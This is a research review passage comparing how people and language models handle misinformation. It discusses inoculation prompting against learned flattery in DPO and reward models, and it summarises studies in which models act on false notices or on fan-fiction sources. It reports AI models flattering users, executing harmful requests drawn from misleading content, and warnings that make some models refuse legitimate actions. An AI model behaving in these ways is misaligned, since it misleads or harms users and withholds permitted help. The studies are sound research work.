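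DPO also complicates the proposed mechanism. When a model trains on demonstrations, the request makes the flawed answer more probable from the start, so the model has less to learn. But DPO scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since training began. If the request is in the prompt for both the model and its starting version, they initially give the flawed answer the same probability, and its score starts at zero. The wrong label therefore starts with as much weight as it would without the request. The request could still change the updates, because they also depend on how probable each answer is.

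A developer could leave the request out when calculating the starting version's probabilities. Suppose the request multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the accurate one by 150. With β at 1, the gap between their scores would start at about 5, and the label's initial weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.007. With β at 0.1, the gap would start at 0.5, and the weight would fall only to 0.38. Whether inoculation protects a model could therefore depend on β, which developers choose for other reasons.

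Developers usually build a reward model by giving a language model a new output layer, whose scores mean nothing until training begins. Before then, a request such as "Prefer the answer that praises the user" has no preference to bring out, so developers could not compare requests in advance as Wichers and colleagues did. They could train the reward model normally and add a request for flattery only during reinforcement learning. This would resemble the experiments on cheating code, but with a reward model's learned bias in place of a faulty test. It would be useful to train models on the same biased pairs with no request, an unrelated request and a request for flattery, then test each model on users who ask neutrally and on users who ask for reassurance.

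## How do models compare with people who meet misinformation?

People learn from unreliable sources without believing everything they hear. If models could do the same with flawed training data, wrong labels would matter less, and a note about the source might be enough to keep a model from learning them. Psychologists have studied for decades how people handle false claims, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested models in similar ways. None of these experiments used preference pairs, and most of the model experiments tested claims in a prompt rather than in training data.

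### How people judge their sources

In 2010, Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and other cognitive scientists argued that people have mental abilities, which they called epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. They reasoned that communication would not last if listeners had no protection against speakers who mislead them. Mercier has since argued that people are far less gullible than is commonly believed.

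Much of the evidence comes from young children. In a classic experiment associated with Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris, a child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* explains that children then prefer to learn new things from the person who was right. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* combined 88 experiments with children aged three to six and found medium-to-large preferences both for knowledgeable informants and for informants with appealing social traits.

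A good record can outweigh confidence. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers choosing between two speakers sided with the confident one on 59% of trials when they knew nothing else about them, but on only about 41% when that speaker had previously been wrong.

Researchers disagree about how children choose whom to learn from. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe evidence for simple rules of thumb, such as expecting nice people to be knowledgeable. But they also report that, from age three, children ask someone good at naming toys for a toy's name and someone good at fixing toys for a repair. In *Savvy or haphazard?*, 176 children took several tests of selective learning, and their scores on different tests were mostly uncorrelated, which counts against a single underlying skill. In *Living in a digital ecology*, three- and four-year-olds distrusted robots and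 voice assistants that had made mistakes, but kept trusting people who had.

Adults also give weight to sources. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis in which a credible source changed attitudes by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations more than a source with little credibility. This means the average person who hears a message from the credible source is more persuaded than about 65% of those who hear it from the less credible one. These figures apply only to attitudes measured right after the message.

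### Repetition makes claims seem truer

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate them alongside new ones. Across the studies, participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for publication bias, of which the researchers found clear signs.

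The effect can last for weeks. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people at intervals from a few minutes to a month and found the effect at every interval. Average truth ratings were 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones.

What happens when people first meet a statement makes a large difference:

| At first exposure | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations |
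|---|---|
| People only read or hear the statements | 0.47 |
| People do an unrelated task with them | 0.42 |
| People judge whether each one is true | 0.10 |
| No warning | 0.44 |
| A general warning that some statements may be false | 0.34 |
| No cue about a particular statement | 0.43 |
| A cue that a particular statement is false | −0.18 |

A general warning did not differ significantly from no warning. Unlike a general warning, a cue shows people which statements to doubt, and cues reversed the effect. Cues about the source, such as a rule that every statement in a female voice is false, gave an effect of −0.73. A provenance label on training data is more like these cues than like a general warning, although real raters are never wrong every time. Labels such as "disputed" or "false" had no reliable effect on average (0.04), but that result comes from only five measurements.

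### Corrections help but often leave something behind

In a standard experiment, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one retracts that claim. Many people still use the liquids to explain the fire, even when they remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. A correction usually makes people rely less on the false claim, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read it, according to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*.

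*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had some influence on average after a correction. This influence was tiny (r = −0.05) and only just statistically significant. The meta-analysis also found that corrections worked less well when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had met it several times, or when the correction came late. *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed evidence on false claims about a person's character, with some studies finding a lasting influence and others none.

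In a 2023 meta-analysis, Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. After corrections to the data, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected that this average combined two different effects.

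Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, explains the problem with an example. Suppose a false claim raises people's belief by 40 points and a correction then lowers it by 20, so 20 points of false belief remain. The meta-analysis would count the drop as +20 and the remaining belief as −20, which average to zero even though the correction worked. When Simmons separated the two effects in the real data, corrections lowered belief by 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 remained. He warns against citing even these figures as general truths, because the studies differ so much.

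Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend the combined measure as a test of whether corrections outweigh the misinformation. They write that only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects, and that the two sets of results seemed to have opposite publication biases, which combining them balanced out. But they also estimate the benefit of correction separately, at 0.39, and say they never claimed that corrections had no effect. Both sides therefore accept that corrections help, though the combined average is a poor guide to how much they help.

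### When the source fades before the message

People who learn that a message came from an unreliable source sometimes find it more persuasive later than they did at first, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. One explanation is that they remember the message but stop associating it with the reason to doubt it. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes a similar failure in which people recall a claim but forget that a correction had tagged it as "false".

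Researchers have disputed the sleeper effect. *The Sleeper Effect* (Capon and Hulbert, 1973) concluded that it appeared only under restrictive conditions. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined the later evidence and found the effect when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had made a strong first impression.

It is easier to show that a source's influence shrinks over time. In *Source memory for advertisements*, people rated the credibility of product claims labeled as coming from either an advertisement or a trustworthy testing organization. The labels made a large difference at first and a much smaller one in a later test (partial η² = 0.46, a large interaction). But credibility ratings fell on average between the two tests, so the advertisements did not necessarily become more convincing, as a sleeper effect would require. Warnings on fake news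 seem to fade similarly, and in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* they helped only briefly.

### Warning people in advance

Prebunking tries to prepare people for false claims before they meet them. It typically warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example of a misleading claim and explains what is wrong with it. Psychologists also call this inoculation, but it differs from inoculation prompting, which asks a model to produce the flaw.

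People who believe fewer false claims after prebunking may have become more sceptical of all claims, rather than better at telling true from false. Suppose someone accepts 80 of 100 true headlines and 40 of 100 false ones before prebunking. If she accepts 80 true and 20 false headlines afterwards, her discernment has improved. If she accepts 60 true and 20 false, she has mostly become more sceptical, because she now rejects 20 more of each.

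Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that forewarnings reduced belief in misinformation less (r = 0.16) than rebuttals given afterwards (r = 0.38). Those figures do not show whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones (discernment) or more sceptical of both. A 2024 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues measured discernment and found that inoculation improved it when combined with prompts to think about accuracy, but not on its own. Unlike a correction, though, prebunking can prepare people for claims that nobody has yet debunked.

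### Models that recognize a bad source and use it anyway

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models ignore untrustworthy documents. They invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that no model could already know the facts, and had GPT-4o write about them in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. They gave each document a web address and instructed the model in the prompt to disregard untrustworthy sources.

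There were three tasks. In one, only a bad source contained the answer, so the model should have said that it did not know. In another, a good and a bad source disagreed about a number, such as an institute's budget. In the last, the model had to write a factual summary without using the bad source. These are the error rates when the bad source was fan fiction and the good one, if any, was the encyclopaedia:

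| Model | Only fan fiction has the answer | The two sources disagree | Summary uses the fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

When the sources disagreed, OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopaedia, so it could identify the better source. When no other source contradicted the fan fiction, it repeated the story's figure nearly every time. All the models could also identify the more reliable sources when asked. In one case, Gemini's reasoning included the point that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story.

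These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. The test shows a gap between what models recognize and what they do, but it doesn't show whether people would do better, because Ahdritz and Kleiman report no results for people on the same tasks.

### Advice from a dog

Bayes' rule gives an exact standard for how much to trust advice. Suppose a question has four options, and an adviser is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The advice should change the log-odds of the suggested option, log(P/(1−P)), by

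$$\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At 25% accuracy, the adviser is guessing, so the change is zero. At 95%, the change is +4.04. At 5%, it is −1.85, because a source that is nearly always wrong is evidence against whatever it suggests, as in Dawid and Skene's method.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, with this standard. As the adviser's stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the log-odds should have risen by 5.89, but they rose by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the suggested option even when the stated accuracy was zero, which should have ruled that option out.

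The prompt "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" raised the log-odds of X by at least 2 on average, enough to take an option from 25% to 71%. Advice from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised them by 0.44, enough to go from 25% to 34%. Explicit warnings not to trust a quoted passage weakened its influence without removing it. When a professor said that the answer was *not* X, both models moved away from X, so they could follow a direct denial even though they did not treat a malicious actor's advice as evidence against X.

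These models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones behave in the same way.

### Informants with a known record

Larger models can use an informant's track record, at least for similar questions. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a version of the experiment with accurate and inaccurate informants. Two villagers forecast a river's level for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times, no better than guessing.

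All six models gave more credence to new forecasts from the better forecaster, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. Five also gave more credence to that villager's claims about hidden natural causes, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, by 18.2 to 30.3 points. The forecasting record made almost no difference when the villager blamed spirits. This may be partly because the models gave spirits almost no credence to begin with. But in a version set in a village where spirits exist, the record still made more difference for natural causes than for spirits in four of these five models.

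Limiting trust in this way is often sensible, and children do something similar when choosing between the toy namer and the toy fixer. A model given provenance labels might therefore learn that physicians are better judges of answers about colds without trusting them more about diet. But Guan's models had the whole record in the prompt, whereas a reward model would have to learn it from thousands of separate judgements.

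Guan compared models directly with people in two other studies, and the models' responses differed from people's in both. People found vague New Age statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. Most models rated the statements more credible from the spiritual leader, and none rated them clearly more credible from the scientist. When a trusted expert called the mechanism behind a religious belief "a mystery", people's confidence in the belief fell by 0.61 points. Models playing the parts of those same people started with similar confidence, but it changed by only −0.25 to +0.09 points.

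### Prebunking for models

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings keep models from acting on false information. They wrote 196 false notices, such as payment demands or schedule changes, and matched each with a genuine one. Five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked them to follow the notice using simulated tools.

Even after rating a false notice 3 or lower, the models carried out the harmful request 27% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Some of this is understandable, since the user had asked for the action and the models could not check a changed schedule.

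A simple warning reduced harmful actions significantly in four of the five models. Full prebunking messages, with misleading examples and refutations, never did better than the warning alone. The warning also had a cost:

| Model | Harmful actions, without and with the warning | Legitimate actions, without and with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
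| Gemma-2-27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

If 100 of 1,000 notices were false, the warning would stop Gemini from taking 22 harmful actions and about 370 legitimate ones. It would stop Gemma-2-27B from taking nearly as many harmful actions but far fewer legitimate ones.

The warning and the prebunks improved the models' discernment on these notices, measured by how reliably they rated genuine notices above false ones. But this did not always change what the models did. Qwen became better at telling the notices apart but still obeyed nearly all of them. In another test, on longer narratives, several messages only made Llama more sceptical of everything, and even an unrelated message had this effect. That test is less informative about misinformation, because an audit of 150 of the supposedly misleading narratives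 found none that was verifiably false.

### How far does the analogy go?

A person who discounts a claim because of its source may forget the source within weeks and start to believe the claim. When the source is given in a model's prompt, it is still there when the model answers, so the model's mistakes are not failures of memory. Training is closer to the human case, because the labels are gone by the time the model answers. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues' random tags affected what a model learned even when a probe could not recover the tag afterwards. If a label reduces what a model learns in the first place, forgetting the label would not bring the error back.

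Prior knowledge only partly protects people and models from misinformation. Ye, Attali and colleagues note that repetition makes statements seem truer even to people who know the relevant facts, but does not reliably do so for extremely implausible statements. Similarly, the warnings that Slocum and colleagues put on false documents reduced models' belief only in egregious claims. A large model may still know far more than its raters, which is why a strong model can sometimes correct a weak supervisor's mistakes.

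Stopping to judge a statement seems to help people more than wanting to be right. Paying people for accuracy does not remove the effect of repetition, but asking them to judge each statement when they first see it nearly does. Models also benefit from being asked to judge. When Kanaan and colleagues stopped asking models to rate credibility, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. Ordinary training has no such step, and it can even reward credulity. When Guo and colleagues rewarded a small artificial model for following hints from any source, it began to follow a source that carried no information.

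People can also look for better evidence. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* reports that children seek out informative speakers even before they know whether those speakers are accurate. A reward model in training cannot ask a rater to look again or consult a physician. A finished model with a search tool can look for evidence, but the SMeL results suggest that searching helps only if the model also discounts the poor sources it finds.

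The analogy between models and people is weakest in how they learn from what they read, which matters most for preference data. A person may learn a claim just by reading it. Reading a false claim in a prompt leaves a model's parameters unchanged, whereas training on the claim changes them, even if the model would call the document untrustworthy when asked. A model that judges sources well in a prompt may therefore still learn false claims from the same sources in training.

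Training can also improve how a model responds to misinformation. Kanaan and colleagues trained two models on 249 false notices, each with a refusal as the correct response, and 249 genuine ones. On real scams and false claims, harmful actions fell from 78% to 27% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 87% to 16% in Gemma-2-9B, though Gemma also carried out fewer legitimate requests. The protection was weaker when the models did not rate credibility first. The false notices in this training were in the prompts, and the models learned the right response to them, whereas a wrong preference label rewards the model for the mistake.
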